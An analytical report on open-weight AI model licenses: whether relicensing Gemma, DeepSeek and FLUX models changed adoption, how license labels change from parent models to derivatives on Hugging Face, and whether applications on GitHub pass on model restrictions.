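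The first figure comes from a post by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as summarized in PulseAugur's *Google's Gemma 4 model sees 50M downloads and 1500 community models*. The second is on the page for basecompute's *gemma-4-E2B-it*, and the third is on Google DeepMind's model card. E2B and E4B are the two smallest of the family's five sizes.

There appears to be no matching count for Gemma 3. The closest figure is Google's total of over 100,000 variants for the earlier models, or about 4,000 a month since the first release in February 2024. Nearly 1,500 variants in a few weeks isn't clearly faster. However, Google's total combines several generations of models, and Google may count variants more broadly than Hugging Face, whose later total for all of Google's models was lower.

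Researchers could still reconstruct the missing count of Gemma 3's derivatives after three months, except for any since deleted. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) uses Hugging Face's available records to count each base model's fine-tunes by month since release, and the same method would work for Gemma 3. Hugging Face provides only totals for downloads, not a history.

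Gemma 4 downloads rose quickly. Latent Space (2026) put them at about 2 million in the first week, compared with 6.7 million for Gemma 3 over the previous year. But first-week downloads are often a poor guide to lasting popularity. Lambert (2026) reports in *Relative Adoption Metric (RAM)* that Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 3 had about three times the typical downloads for a leading model of its size after seven days, but only about half the typical number after thirty.

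The Gemma family had passed a billion downloads by August 2026, according to TNW's *Google says Gemma has passed a billion downloads*. The total had been 400 million in early April, so the family gained more downloads in under five months than in its first two years. Google didn't say how many of these came from Gemma 4. Downloads of open models in general were also growing quickly. Lambert and Brand found that total downloads of the American models they track had quadrupled in the year to March 2026, before Google changed its license.

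Even a large rise in derivatives would be hard to credit to the license, because Gemma 4 is a much better model. On the AIME 2026 mathematics test, its 31-billion-parameter version scored 89.2%, compared with 20.8% for the largest Gemma 3, which ran without a reasoning mode. The small E4B version also beat the largest Gemma 3 on that test, so people with modest hardware had a far stronger model to build on.

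Difference-in-differences can't separate the effect of the license from the effect of model quality here, because both changed on the same day. Google could have provided a cleaner test by putting Gemma 3 under Apache 2.0 a few months before releasing its successor. Qwen is also an awkward comparison family. Most of its models stayed under Apache 2.0 throughout, but Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 in February 2026, which would have changed Qwen's growth at about the same time.

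The old terms may also have deterred fewer people than their wording suggests. Laufer and colleagues found that when derivatives of Gemma-licensed models carried a different license label, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT. Some uploaders were therefore treating Gemma as permissively licensed before it was. Google's license change made little difference to them, and any real effect should appear mainly among companies.

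### DeepSeek's move to MIT

DeepSeek made a similar change earlier. It released its V3 model in December 2024 under its own agreement, which Chae and colleagues group with licenses with use restrictions. The following month it released R1, a reasoning model trained from the V3 base, under the MIT license.

R1 drew worldwide attention because it came close to the best closed models of the time, so its derivatives are weak evidence of its license's effect. A better comparison would be between the original V3 and the updated version that DeepSeek released under MIT in March 2025. The two have the same design and number of parameters and came out three months apart. The update was stronger, but the gap was much smaller than the one between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. No published study seems to have counted the derivatives of each.

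The answer might not be very informative, because few people can afford to fine-tune a model of that size under any license. Relicensing could instead have made companies more willing to run DeepSeek's models unmodified. Lambert and Brand report that DeepSeek handled 31.1% of the text processed by the leading open models in January 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models. If a license brought DeepSeek more customers of this kind, the number of derivative models would barely change.

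DeepSeek's license change also makes other companies' changes harder to study. Lambert credits mostly Chinese developers with setting the standard for better licenses on strong open models, and sees American companies following them. If most developers change their licenses within a year or two of each other, researchers will run out of model families with unchanged terms to use for comparison.

### FLUX.1 [dev] and FLUX.1 [schnell]

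Sibling models released together can be compared without a difference in timing. Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 [dev] under a non-commercial license and FLUX.1 [schnell] under Apache 2.0 on the same day. Both have 12 billion parameters.

FLUX.1 [dev] had more children than any other model on the Hub in Laufer and colleagues' data, and therefore more than schnell, even though dev has the stricter license. The size of the gap is unclear because there is no comparable count for schnell. The license was not the most important factor in this case, and differences in how the company trained the two models probably explain why people preferred dev.

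Image generators of this type start with random noise and turn it into a picture over a series of steps. The sample code on Black Forest Labs' model card for FLUX.1 [dev] uses 50 steps. The company trained schnell by a method called distillation to produce an image in one to four steps, according to a copy of its card published by Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning tools. (FLUX.1 [dev] is also distilled, but by a different method that shortens the process much less.) Schnell is therefore much faster, but further training tends to disrupt its ability to produce images in so few steps, which makes it a worse starting point for fine-tuners.

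The restricted model also has better image quality. Black Forest Labs describes FLUX.1 [dev] as second only to its best closed model and makes no such claim for schnell. The company says it puts its most capable open-weight models under licenses with enforceable restrictions, so the restricted sibling will usually be the one more people want to build on.

The non-commercial terms are also less restrictive than their name suggests. The model card for FLUX.1 [dev] states more plainly than the license that people may use the images it generates commercially, so an artist who plans to sell pictures may see no reason to settle for schnell.

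Gating, at least, probably doesn't explain the difference, because the original Apache-licensed schnell evidently had a gate on the Hub as well. Unsloth says it published its copy so that people could download the model without going through a gate.

Some developers merge the sibling models. The repository *FLUX.1 Merged Models* contains merges in several proportions, intended to give results close to those of FLUX.1 [dev] in fewer steps. According to its page, both licenses apply, so the merged models carry the non-commercial restriction.

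### FLUX.2 [klein] 9B and 4B

In one respect, the FLUX.2 [klein] models make a better pair than the FLUX.1 siblings, whose main difference is step-reducing distillation. According to Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), the 9-billion-parameter models have a non-commercial license and the 4-billion-parameter models have Apache 2.0. Each size comes in a distilled version and a "base" version without that distillation, so researchers can remove this difference by comparing the two base models.

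The remaining difference is size. Comfy, the company behind ComfyUI, recommends the 9B base model for fine-tuning and for work that needs the model's full capacity. But it found that this model needs 21.7 gigabytes of graphics memory to generate an image, compared with 9.2 for the 4B base model. Many hobbyists have graphics cards that can run only the smaller one. A larger family for the 4B model could be due to its license or its lower memory needs, while a larger family for the 9B model could be due to its quality.

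Published counts don't yet show whether the 9B or the 4B model has more derivatives. The page for one fine-tune, *Dark Beast KLEIN 9b* (GuangyuanSD, 2026), lists 23 fine-tunes of what appears to be the 9B model, not counting adapters. There is no matching figure for the 4B model.

Copies of the restricted model make its family harder to count. SceneWorks offers a quantized version of the 9B model for Apple computers. The download includes the license file, but users don't have to click to accept the license. Someone who builds on this copy may list it as the parent model instead of the original. Black Forest Labs also asks websites to remove models that people misuse, which could lower the visible count further.

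Even a perfectly matched pair of sibling models would be weak evidence. In *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80% of all fine-tunes. When fine-tunes are that concentrated, two similar models under the same license can easily differ tenfold in how many they have because the makers of a popular tool adopted one of them. A researcher would need dozens of sibling pairs, including some where the permissive model is stronger, to distinguish a license effect of 20 or 30% from chance.

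## How license labels change from parent to derivative

A license that deters nobody can still matter if the people who build on a model keep its terms on their own versions. Someone who downloads a fine-tune usually looks at its page, and learns most of what they know about their obligations from the license label there. If a Gemma 3 fine-tune carries an Apache label, the next developer to build on it will probably never hear of Google's restrictions.

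Three large studies compare the license labels of parent models with those of their derivatives. All three find that most derivatives keep the parent's label, and that when a non-commercial label changes, it often becomes Apache. Their results differ on several other changes.

### Parents and children among 1.86 million models

Laufer and colleagues built their family trees from the metadata of every public model on the Hub, linking a model to a parent wherever its uploader had named one. The links cover fine-tunes, adapters, quantizations and merges, but omit any relationship that uploaders did not declare. The sample is far larger than the roughly 15,000 models that Duan, Du and colleagues checked for copyleft violations.

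The researchers borrow their vocabulary from genetics and call a difference between parent and child a mutation. For a trait that can have several values, such as supported languages, a mutation can be partial:

mutation = 1 − (values both models list ÷ values either model lists).

If a parent lists English, French and German and its child lists English, French and Spanish, they share two of four languages, so the mutation is 0.5. Nearly every model has one license label, so a parent-child link scores 0 if the label stays the same and 1 if it changes. The mutation rate is the average score over all links.

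The license label changed in 14.98% of 320,065 links between parent and derivative, or about 48,000 cases. These links can't all be fine-tunes, because the same data contain only 191,072 fine-tuning links. Someone who quantizes a model may copy its card, while someone who fine-tunes it has more reason to write a new one. Quantized and fine-tuned models could therefore have very different rates of license change, but the paper gives only a combined rate.

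A mutation also seems to require a license label on both the parent model and the derivative. If an uploader fine-tunes a Llama model and leaves the license field blank, the derivative's label no longer shows Meta's terms, but this probably doesn't count as a mutation.

### Fitting an order to the changes

Laufer and colleagues then asked whether the changes run in a consistent direction. For each pair of licenses, they counted the changes each way and called the more common direction a drift. In an invented example, if 500 children of Gemma-licensed models had Apache labels and 40 children of Apache-licensed models had Gemma labels, the drift would run from Gemma to Apache. The 20 most common labels form 190 possible pairs, and the researchers found drifts in 140 of them.

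They then looked for the order of the 20 labels that matches the most drifts. If labels drift from Gemma to MIT, from MIT to Apache and from Gemma to Apache, the order Gemma, MIT, Apache matches all three. If the last drift ran from Apache to Gemma instead, the drifts would form a cycle, and no order would match all three.

The best order matches 132 of the 140 drifts and 84.26% of the individual changes. Roughly 40,000 changes followed the order and 7,500 went against it. Another 272,000 links showed no change.

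| Place in the order | License labels | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | gemma, llama3.1, llama3.2, openrail++, creativeml-openrail-m | Use restrictions |
| 6 | cc-by-nc-4.0 | Non-commercial |
| 7–8 | llama3, llama2 | Use restrictions |
| 9–10 | mit, afl-3.0 | Permissive |
| 11–12 | bigscience-bloom-rail-1.0, llama3.3 | Use restrictions |
| 13 | apache-2.0 | Permissive |
| 14 | cc-by-nc-sa-4.0 | Non-commercial and share-alike |
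| 15 | cc-by-4.0 | Permissive, with credit |
| 16 | openrail | Use restrictions |
| 17 | artistic-2.0 | Permissive |
| 18–19 | cc-by-sa-4.0, gpl-3.0 | Copyleft |
| 20 | cc | Creative Commons, version unspecified |

The paper states that if changes were random, no order could capture much more than half of them. This benchmark is too low, because the researchers chose the order to fit the data. With three licenses and a coin flip deciding the direction of each drift, six of the eight possible outcomes fit some order perfectly, and the best order captures 92% of the drifts on average. Random data are much harder to fit with 20 licenses and 140 drifts, though, and chance would almost never produce 132 matches. So the changes do have a direction, although it is less clear what that direction means.

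### Net direction and frequency

The direction of drift between two licenses depends on how many children each license's models have, as well as how often those children change labels. Suppose Apache models have 150,000 children and 0.2% of them switch to the GPL, while GPL models have 1,000 children and 20% of them switch to Apache. That makes 300 changes to the GPL and 200 to Apache, so the net drift is toward the GPL, even though children of GPL models switch a hundred times as often.

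This could explain why uncommon labels such as gpl-3.0, artistic-2.0 and cc come last. Few popular base models carry these labels, so few links can start from them, but some uploaders still choose unusual licenses for derivatives of popular models. None of the ten most-used base models in Stalnaker and colleagues' 2024 data had a GPL, Artistic or Creative Commons license.

The same reasoning makes the drift from Gemma to Apache more convincing. Apache is by far the most common label, so Apache models almost certainly have more children than Gemma-licensed ones, and even a low rate of switching from Apache to Gemma would reverse the drift. Children of Gemma models must therefore switch to Apache at a much higher rate than children of Apache models switch to Gemma.

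The paper's data show that uploaders tend to replace Gemma, most Llama, and some OpenRAIL and CC-BY-NC labels with others, often Apache or MIT. They don't show that uploaders are moving toward copyleft. The paper's summary that licenses drift toward "permissive or copyleft" terms needs correcting, because the paper counts CC-BY and CC-BY-NC as copyleft, though neither is a share-alike license. Three of the last eight labels in the order are share-alike licenses, and one of those also bars commercial use. Another of the eight, openrail, has use restrictions.

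The order also leaves out the label "other", which covers the non-commercial license of FLUX.1 [dev], so it does not show whether people who build on FLUX keep its terms.

### The rate for restrictive parents

The overall rate of 15% averages over all parents, most of which probably have permissive licenses. If 80% of links started from permissively licensed parents and 8% of those changed labels, while 43% of the remaining links did, the overall rate would still be 15%. A developer considering a pass-on clause needs the rate for parents with non-permissive licenses, but the paper doesn't report rates by license.

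A high rate of unchanged labels isn't evidence that pass-on clauses work, because people who fine-tune an Apache model usually keep the Apache license even though they are mostly free to choose another. Evidence of an effect would be that derivatives keep restrictive labels more often than permissive ones.

*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* provides figures for a rough comparison. It used data from January 2025 to trace chains of language models, each running from an original base model to a model with no children. Among 60,965 chains built from declared labels, over 92% kept the same license throughout. For every 100 chains that stayed under CC-BY-NC, about 17 went from CC-BY-NC to Apache. For every 100 that stayed under MIT, between six and seven went from MIT to Apache, and for every 100 that stayed under Apache, fewer than one went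 from Apache to MIT.

Derivatives appear to keep the non-commercial label less often than the permissive ones. If its terms made uploaders more careful, one would expect the opposite. The comparison is incomplete because the study lists only the 15 most common sequences, and CC-BY-NC chains may also have switched to licenses outside that list. No change from a Llama label was common enough to appear, so these figures don't show how often labels with use restrictions change.

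### Blank labels and repeated counts

Stalnaker and colleagues made a similar comparison with their July 2024 data and found that licensing differed in 24% of 274,104 parent-child relationships. Unlike Laufer and colleagues, they counted blank license labels.

| Difference | Relationships | Share of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Parent and child have entirely different licenses | 36,441 | 54.8% |
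| Parent has a label, child has none | 19,435 | 29.2% |
| Child has a label, parent has none | 10,548 | 15.9% |
| Child adds or drops one of several licenses | 36 | Under 0.1% |

The rate falls to 15% if we exclude pairs in which only one model has a label, which is almost exactly what Laufer and colleagues found. Excluding pairs in which neither model has a label would raise it somewhat. Blank labels therefore explain most of the gap between the two studies. Terms also commonly disappear through blank labels, more than half as often as through an outright change.

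The researchers write that a dropped label is unlikely to return later in the chain, and cite the 15.9% figure. That figure is the share of all differences in which the child gained a label, and many of the parents may never have had one. The table doesn't show how likely a later uploader is to restore a lost license.

A bigger problem is that these counts seem to include some links more than once. The family graph contains only 126,320 links, fewer than half of the 274,104 relationships counted. The larger number seems to come from adding up the links in 53,151 separate chains. The chains average 6.2 models, or 5.2 links, and 53,151 × 5.2 is about 276,000. If so, a link near the top of a family is counted once for every chain that passes through it. One relabeled merge with 500 chains below it would add 500 to the total.

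This may be why some of the changes conflict with the order that Laufer and colleagues found. CC-BY-NC is well ahead of CC-BY in that order, but CC-BY labels became CC-BY-NC 2,626 times and the reverse happened only 1,444 times. Apache also changed to MIT more often than MIT changed to Apache, which conflicts with the order too. The largest flow fits the order, with 11,001 changes from CC-BY-NC to Apache and 7,427 in reverse. Still, 40% of the changes between those two licenses added a restriction.

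Some of these changes only swapped one label for another on the same license, so they didn't affect anyone's obligations. Labels changed from "other" to llama3 1,720 times and from llama3 to "other" 1,083 times. When Stalnaker and colleagues later checked 10,000 popular models labeled "other", they found Llama 3 named as the actual license for 269 of them.

Other changes correct the parent's license information. The prolific quantizer TheBloke found that a merged model's maker had labeled its license "other", although the model descended from Llama 2. TheBloke kept that label on the quantized copy but added Meta's license files and explained on the card that both licenses seemed to apply. Comparing the two labels would show no change, even though TheBloke had restored terms missing from the parent's page.

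Other uploaders keep the license label but ignore its terms. Of 3,335 models with the llama3 label, only 473 (14.2%) had names beginning with "llama3", as Meta's naming rule requires. That figure may be too low if the search missed spellings such as "Llama-3", but more than a quarter of the names didn't contain "llama" at all. Most of these uploaders presumably knew whose license applied, since they had chosen the right label.

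The clearest conflict involves CC-BY-NC-ND, a license that forbids people to share modified versions. Stalnaker and colleagues counted 1,180 cases in which a model under this license had a child under CC-BY-NC. If a fine-tune is legally a modified version, the parent's license barred people from publishing these children under any license. The number of distinct models may be much smaller because of repeated counting.

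### Filling in the missing labels

In the study of language-model chains, 188,976 of the 317,133 models had no declared license. Because so many labels were missing, the researchers trained a classifier to predict them. They trained it on models with known licenses, using each repository's tags and the names of the technical settings in the configuration file that comes with most language models.

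Including the guesses raised the number of chains from 60,965 to 131,356 and the number of distinct license sequences from 250 to 419. The researchers judged a sequence incompatible if it contained at least one problematic change, such as a non-commercial license followed by Apache. By this standard, 34.8% of the sequences were incompatible before the guesses were included and 36.8% afterward.

This figure counts each distinct license sequence once, whether it occurs in one chain or in 30,000, so it doesn't show that a third of model families violate a license. Over 92% of the declared chains kept a single license and so can't contain an incompatible change, which means fewer than 8% can contain a conflict of this kind. The count of incompatible sequences also includes the permissive-to-copyleft changes that the study treats only as risk indicators.

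Excluding the guesses, changes from non-commercial to commercial terms made up 44.7% of the problems found in the incompatible sequences. Another 19.3% involved a Llama or Gemma license followed by an ordinary one, and 5.3% involved a RAIL license followed by one without its use restrictions. These shares also describe sequences, not models.

The guessed labels aren't accurate enough to measure how licenses change. In a test on models with known licenses, the classifier was right 74.2% of the time. A wrong guess at one end of a parent-derivative link can create a change that never happened, and wrong guesses at both ends can hide a real one. Since real changes affect perhaps one link in seven and about one guess in four is wrong, errors can easily outnumber real changes. In the declared data, chains that went from MIT to Apache were more than three times as common as the reverse, but after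 the researchers added the guesses, Apache to MIT was more common.

The classifier predicts which license an uploader with a similar repository would probably have chosen. But a blank license field may mean that the uploader forgot to fill it in or that they never gave anyone permission to use their work, and a predicted Apache label doesn't grant that permission.

Undeclared parents are harder to recover than undeclared licenses, and these missing parents may lead all three studies to understate how often license terms disappear. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) proposes a way to find them without relying on uploaders' reports. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to the text it trained on, and models later made from it should inherit part of that increase. A suspected child that shows the increase probably descends from that parent.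 The method doesn't require access to the models' internals, and the paper gives license compliance as one reason to trace a model's descendants to the last generation.

### Languages, tasks and model cards

Other traits also change from parent to derivative. Laufer and colleagues found that large base models tend to list many languages, while their derivatives list one or a few, most often English. The task label, such as translation or text generation, changed on 23% of parent-derivative links. Where both parent and derivative had a model card, the parent's was about twice as long on average.

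The researchers also compared the metadata of whole families, using a measure that gives more weight to rare terms. Siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random changes would produce the opposite result. If each child changed a random 10% of its parent's traits, it would share 90% with the parent but only about 81% with a sibling. Siblings must therefore be changing in the same ways.

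These are all changes in how the models are described. A fine-tune whose card lists only English may still answer in French, because editing the card doesn't change the model. The study didn't compare weights or test what the models could do.

Nobody has shown that any of these changes varies with the parent's license. The paper reports licenses, languages, tasks and card lengths separately, so it can't show whether children of restrictively licensed models differ from their parents more than other children do, or in different ways. The data are public, so a researcher could compare parent-child similarity under each type of license. The comparison would have to leave out the license tag, which is part of the metadata and would otherwise make relabeled children look less similar. It would also have to treat fine-tunes and quantizations separately, since a license that deterred fine-tuners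 but not quantizers would make the remaining children look more like their parents.

### Why labels change

Laufer and colleagues suggest that market and social pressure toward openness outweighs uploaders' fear of legal action. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the metadata on a model card lets visitors filter models and see the license, so an uploader might attract more users by giving a fine-tune a permissive label such as Apache.

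Upload software could produce the same drift even if no uploader prefers a particular license. Unsloth's fine-tuning tools can write a model card for the user, and three such cards have nearly identical text. One is for a model that Descant uploaded with a Gemma 3 tag, another is for a model that saucam uploaded with a Llama tag, and the third is for deveg's *day1-train-model*, a fine-tune of a small Qwen model. All three cards list the license as Apache 2.0 and the language as English. Apache is the right label for that Qwen model, but not for a derivative of Gemma 3 or Llama.

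If the tool fills in Apache and English regardless of the parent model, that would explain several of the findings. Restrictive labels would drift toward Apache, language lists would shrink to English, and siblings would resemble each other because the same program generated their descriptions. Cards would also get shorter. The file with saucam's card is only 571 bytes. It lists the parent as "lora_unsloth_unopt_full", with no owner, so a study of declared parents would probably fail to connect the model to the Llama family.

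Three cards are too few to show how much of the drift comes from templates. About 30% of derivatives have cards that include the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", but the Unsloth text contains neither phrase, so the true share of templated cards is probably higher. Templates could also reduce the drift, because a tool that copied the parent's label would leave the license unchanged without the uploader having decided to comply.

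Ignorance and carelessness surely play a part too. In the thread *Add License Tag*, the user robinsmits asked Unsloth to add a missing license to one of its repositories, and someone at the company replied "Whoops!!" and added the Apache license. robinsmits suspected the missing tag was causing problems for people submitting adapters to a public leaderboard. If so, uploaders who cared about their ranking had a reason to enter some license, though not necessarily the correct one.

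Stalnaker and colleagues suggest that people choose licenses they already know, with software developers favoring Apache or MIT and data scientists favoring Creative Commons. Derivatives often change from Apache to CC-BY-NC and from CC-BY-NC to Apache. Familiarity fits this pattern better than a preference for openness does, because someone who wanted openness wouldn't add a ban on commercial use to an Apache model. Some developers may have added the ban to comply with another license. In one case the researchers traced, a developer had fine-tuned a model on non-commercial data and labeled the result CC-BY-NC. Another developer then merged it with an Apache-licensed Mistral model and listed both licenses.

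Weak enforcement allows uploaders to replace license labels, but it doesn't explain why they usually choose Apache. An uploader who expects no consequences can keep Google's label as safely as remove it, and keeping it takes less effort. The switch to Apache must have another cause, perhaps a template, a habit or a wish for more users.

Interviews are better evidence of what uploaders intended, but the Hub's records could show how much templates matter. The Hub keeps a history of changes to each model card, and Descant's history includes a change titled "Unsloth Model Card". Researchers could check whether a tool or a person first entered the license label on Apache-labeled derivatives of Gemma and Llama models. If it was usually a tool, software that copied the parent's license by default would keep many more restrictions visible, without anyone rewriting a license or going to court.

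## Whether restrictions reach the applications built on models

Most people who use an open-weight model do so through an application, such as a coding assistant, and never see the model's page. They will learn about the restrictions in its license only if the application's developer passes them on. Three audits from overlapping teams at Queen's University in Canada traced licenses from training datasets to models on Hugging Face, and then to applications on GitHub. They found that an application's license almost never repeats the restrictions on the model it uses. The researchers call many of these cases violations, but an application can lawfully have a different license from its model, and the researchers didn't collect most of the facts needed to establish a breach.

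### Linking models to applications

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected metadata on 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models. They linked datasets to models through the training data that uploaders declare. Applications have no similar declaration, so the researchers searched Python files on GitHub for the names of the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes. Since a name can appear in a comment, they parsed each file and kept it only if the code loaded the model. This left 136,375 repositories using 6,999 models.

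They then ran ScanCode, a program that recognizes license texts, on each repository's license and notice files and sorted the results into categories. One category, AI-specific licenses, contains OpenRAIL, Llama's license and others with use restrictions.

The researchers flagged a license conflict in 128,568 of 362,424 links between a model and an application, or 35.5%. In 84.9% of these cases, the model had an AI-specific license and the application had a permissive one. In another 7.0%, the model had a non-commercial license and the application had a permissive one. Applications kept the AI-specific category only 0.4% of the time.

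The 35.5% figure is a share of all links, including those from permissively licensed models, which have few restrictions to drop, so it is not the rate at which developers drop restrictions. Applications almost never keep an AI-specific label, so the figure mostly measures the share of links that start from a model with one, which is at least 30%.

The next table compares how often applications kept their model's license category with how common that category is among all application licenses in the data. If developers chose a license without looking at the model's license, the two columns would be about equal.

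| Category | Applications that kept it | Share of all application licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 91.9% | 90.6% |
| Copyleft | 25.3% | 6.3% |
| Non-commercial | 6.7% | 0.9% |
| Share-alike (weaker copyleft) | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| AI-specific | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Applications built on permissively licensed models keep a permissive license at nearly the rate expected by chance. The high retention rate therefore isn't evidence that developers respect those licenses, since nine in ten applications would have had a permissive license anyway. The retention rate for AI-specific licenses is tiny mainly because hardly anyone publishes software under one. Copyleft and non-commercial licenses carry over more often than chance would predict, perhaps because the same team sometimes publishes a model and the code that runs it under one license.

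The conflict rate also depends heavily on which rules decide whether licenses are compatible. When Jewitt and colleagues checked the same links against two other rule tables, the rate was 3.2% with the European Union's table and 1.1% with the one from *PeaTMOSS* (2024), an earlier dataset of models and the software that uses them. (*PeaTMOSS* itself reported 0.24%, but left almost half of its license pairs unassessed.) Removing every conflict listed for AI-specific licenses lowers the 35.5% rate to about 5%, so most of that rate depends on what an AI-specific license requires of an application.

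### LicenseRec and the solvable conflicts

The researchers built a program called LicenseRec to find these conflicts and suggest fixes. Its rules combine an existing compatibility table for software licenses, the official Creative Commons rules and the team's own reading of AI licenses. It uses these rules to check whether the licenses of two linked items are compatible. If they aren't, it finds the licenses that would satisfy every upstream component and recommends the most common ones.

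A license conflict counts as solvable if at least one license for the application would satisfy the terms of every model it uses. Suppose an MIT-licensed application uses a single model under the GPL. The developer could solve the conflict by switching the application to the GPL. If the application also used an OpenRAIL model, there might be no license that satisfies both models' terms, and the developer would then have to replace one of the models.

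By this test, 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications are solvable. That means a suitable license exists on paper, not that any developer adopted one or would want to. A company may have chosen MIT so that customers could use its code freely, and changing the license of a shared project can require the consent of everyone who wrote part of it. (For conflicts between datasets and models, the paper gives 78.0% as solvable and 14.2% as unsolvable, which leaves about 8% unexplained.)

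Many applications may also not need to change their license. The researchers interpret AI licenses as commonly requiring an application to include the model's terms, even where the application's code has a different license. A developer who had to comply could then add a copy of the model's license and leave the code under MIT.

### From training data to application

In *Don't Trust the Label* (July 2026), Jewitt, Li and colleagues traced 232,270 complete chains, each linking one dataset, one model and one application. Of these, 62.3% included at least one item with no recognizable license. In the other 87,639 chains, permissive terms survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, while terms in every category with stronger obligations survived less than 7% of the time. Share-alike terms survived in 739 of 15,678 chains.

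These end-to-end figures start with the dataset's license, so they don't show how often applications keep the model's. The two steps can differ greatly:

| Category | Kept from dataset to model | Kept from model to application |
|---|---|---|
| AI-specific | 55.8% | 4.2% |
| Copyleft | 0.9% | 39.0% |

Very few models trained on copyleft datasets keep the copyleft terms. Whether dropping those terms breaks the dataset's license depends on whether the license applies to the trained model, which courts haven't settled. Applications keep copyleft terms far more often than they keep AI-specific ones, and the researchers point out that programmers have decades of experience with copyleft and tools to check for it.

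Counting chains gives a lot of weight to a few popular models. The text-matching model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has 21 declared training datasets, and 1,656 applications use it. It could therefore account for as many as 34,776 chains, or 15% of the total.

This way of counting is one reason the July audit found that applications kept AI-specific licenses 4.2% of the time, compared with 0.4% in the 2025 audit. Suppose two models have 100 applications each. The first declares one dataset, and none of its applications keep the license. The second declares ten datasets, and four of its applications keep the license. Four of the 200 links between models and applications then keep the license, or 2%. Counting chains from dataset to model to application raises the share to 40 of 1,100, or 3.6%, because each of the second model's applications is counted ten times.

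The two audits also cover different models. The July audit could include only models with declared training data, and just 7.1% of models on the Hub declare any. The 2025 audit linked models to applications without that requirement. Its sample of applications was also more than five times as large and may have contained more casual projects. The published figures don't show how much each difference contributes to the gap between the results, but they are not evidence that developers became ten times more careful within a year.

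### Permissive licenses without their text

Permissive licenses require anyone who redistributes a work to include the license text as well as the notices. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, February 2026) checked for both in chains where the dataset, model and application were all labeled with MIT, Apache 2.0 or the similar BSD license.

| | Number checked | Full license text | Copyright notice | Both |
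|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

An organization's prominence made little difference. Only 7 of 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent organizations on the Hub had both. The gap between models and applications probably comes from the websites' different conventions, since GitHub projects conventionally include a license file, while Hugging Face uploaders usually just name a license in the model card.

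This audit makes carelessness a more plausible explanation for the loss of restrictive terms. A developer might drop a ban on commercial use to make money, but gains nothing by leaving out the text of the MIT license. If developers neglect a duty that takes a minute and costs nothing, many who drop use restrictions probably haven't thought about them either. The same neglect is common when programmers copy ordinary software.

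But a missing license text isn't always a breach. All 116 Google datasets and models in the sample lacked the full text, but the license's conditions bind the people who receive a work, so Google can't infringe its own copyright by leaving the text out. The omission does make compliance harder for others, who have to find the text elsewhere before they can pass it on.

The researchers also checked 2,104 links between the few models that had both text and notice and the applications that used them. The application reproduced the model's notice in 121 cases, or 5.75%. Many of the other applications may have had no duty to do so, because they didn't distribute a copy of the model.

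### A lost label and a breach

StarCoder, a code-writing model with 15.5 billion parameters from the BigCode collaboration, shows that an application can lose a model's license label without breaching the license. StarCoder has an OpenRAIL license, but of the 321 applications with a known license that use it, 314 don't have an AI-specific license. Jewitt and colleagues write that no record of the OpenRAIL prohibitions survives for those 314.

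The license, reproduced in AboutCode's *BigCode Open RAIL-M v1 License Agreement*, covers the model's weights and expressly excludes source code. BigCode releases its own code for the StarCoder models under Apache 2.0. An audit that compares license labels could therefore count BigCode among the developers who dropped StarCoder's restrictions.

An application can use StarCoder without containing it. Its code needs only a line that names the model, and when someone runs the program, their computer downloads the weights (about 31 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter) from Hugging Face. BigCode says users must accept the license before getting access, and the page for a related model, BigCode's *StarCoderBase*, has such a gate. In that case the application's developer hasn't passed the model to anyone, and the user has agreed directly to the restrictions, which remain on the model's page.

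In preliminary results from the 2025 audit, 81.5% of repositories that use closed models through a company's online service also had permissive licenses. These repositories can't contain the company's weights, so an MIT license on their code doesn't relicense the model. Comparing license labels gives no reason to think that an MIT license on code that downloads StarCoder relicenses StarCoder either.

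StarCoder's license counts a developer as sharing the model if it distributes the weights or lets customers use the model online, and sharing triggers OpenRAIL's pass-on clause. According to BigCode, a company that sells a coding assistant built on StarCoder can comply through its terms of service or another document that binds its customers, such as the product documentation. An audit of license files on GitHub would usually miss these documents, so a company that complied fully could look the same as one that ignored the license.

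| What a developer does with StarCoder | What the license requires | Where to find evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes code that downloads it from BigCode's page | No particular license for the code | The model name in the code |
| Includes the weights in a program | A copy of the license, the original notices and documentation, and terms that impose the restrictions | The installation files |
| Offers it as an online service | The same as for including the weights | Terms of service and product documentation |
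| Uses it only within a company | Compliance with the use restrictions | Mostly private records |

Some developers do distribute weights, so we can't assume every lost label is harmless. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) found 1,468 Android apps that ran a model on the phone and 1,341 that used one on a remote server. These proportions don't apply to the GitHub data, because most of those models were different in kind from today's chatbots and phone apps aren't Python repositories.

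Losing the model's license label can mislead a company even when nobody has broken the license, because the company may assume that the MIT label on a coding tool covers the model too. The restrictions may also have little influence on people who use the tool through a website, since they never go through the gated download page on Hugging Face. The audits are weak evidence of breach, but good evidence that people can seldom learn about the model's terms from an application's license.

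### What developers said about reported conflicts

In a separate study, *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced 68,778 chains from 12,180 GitHub repositories and flagged a license conflict in 52% of them. They presented some of their findings to the developers concerned.

The rules for identifying license conflicts were strict. The most common conflict between an application and a model, at 23.5%, was an application with no license that used an Apache-licensed model. Another 15.1% were MIT-licensed applications that used Apache-licensed models. Neither combination is normally a breach. An application with no license gives other people fewer rights than Apache does, but Apache allows this. Developers may also release their own code under MIT while keeping Apache's terms for the parts they borrowed.

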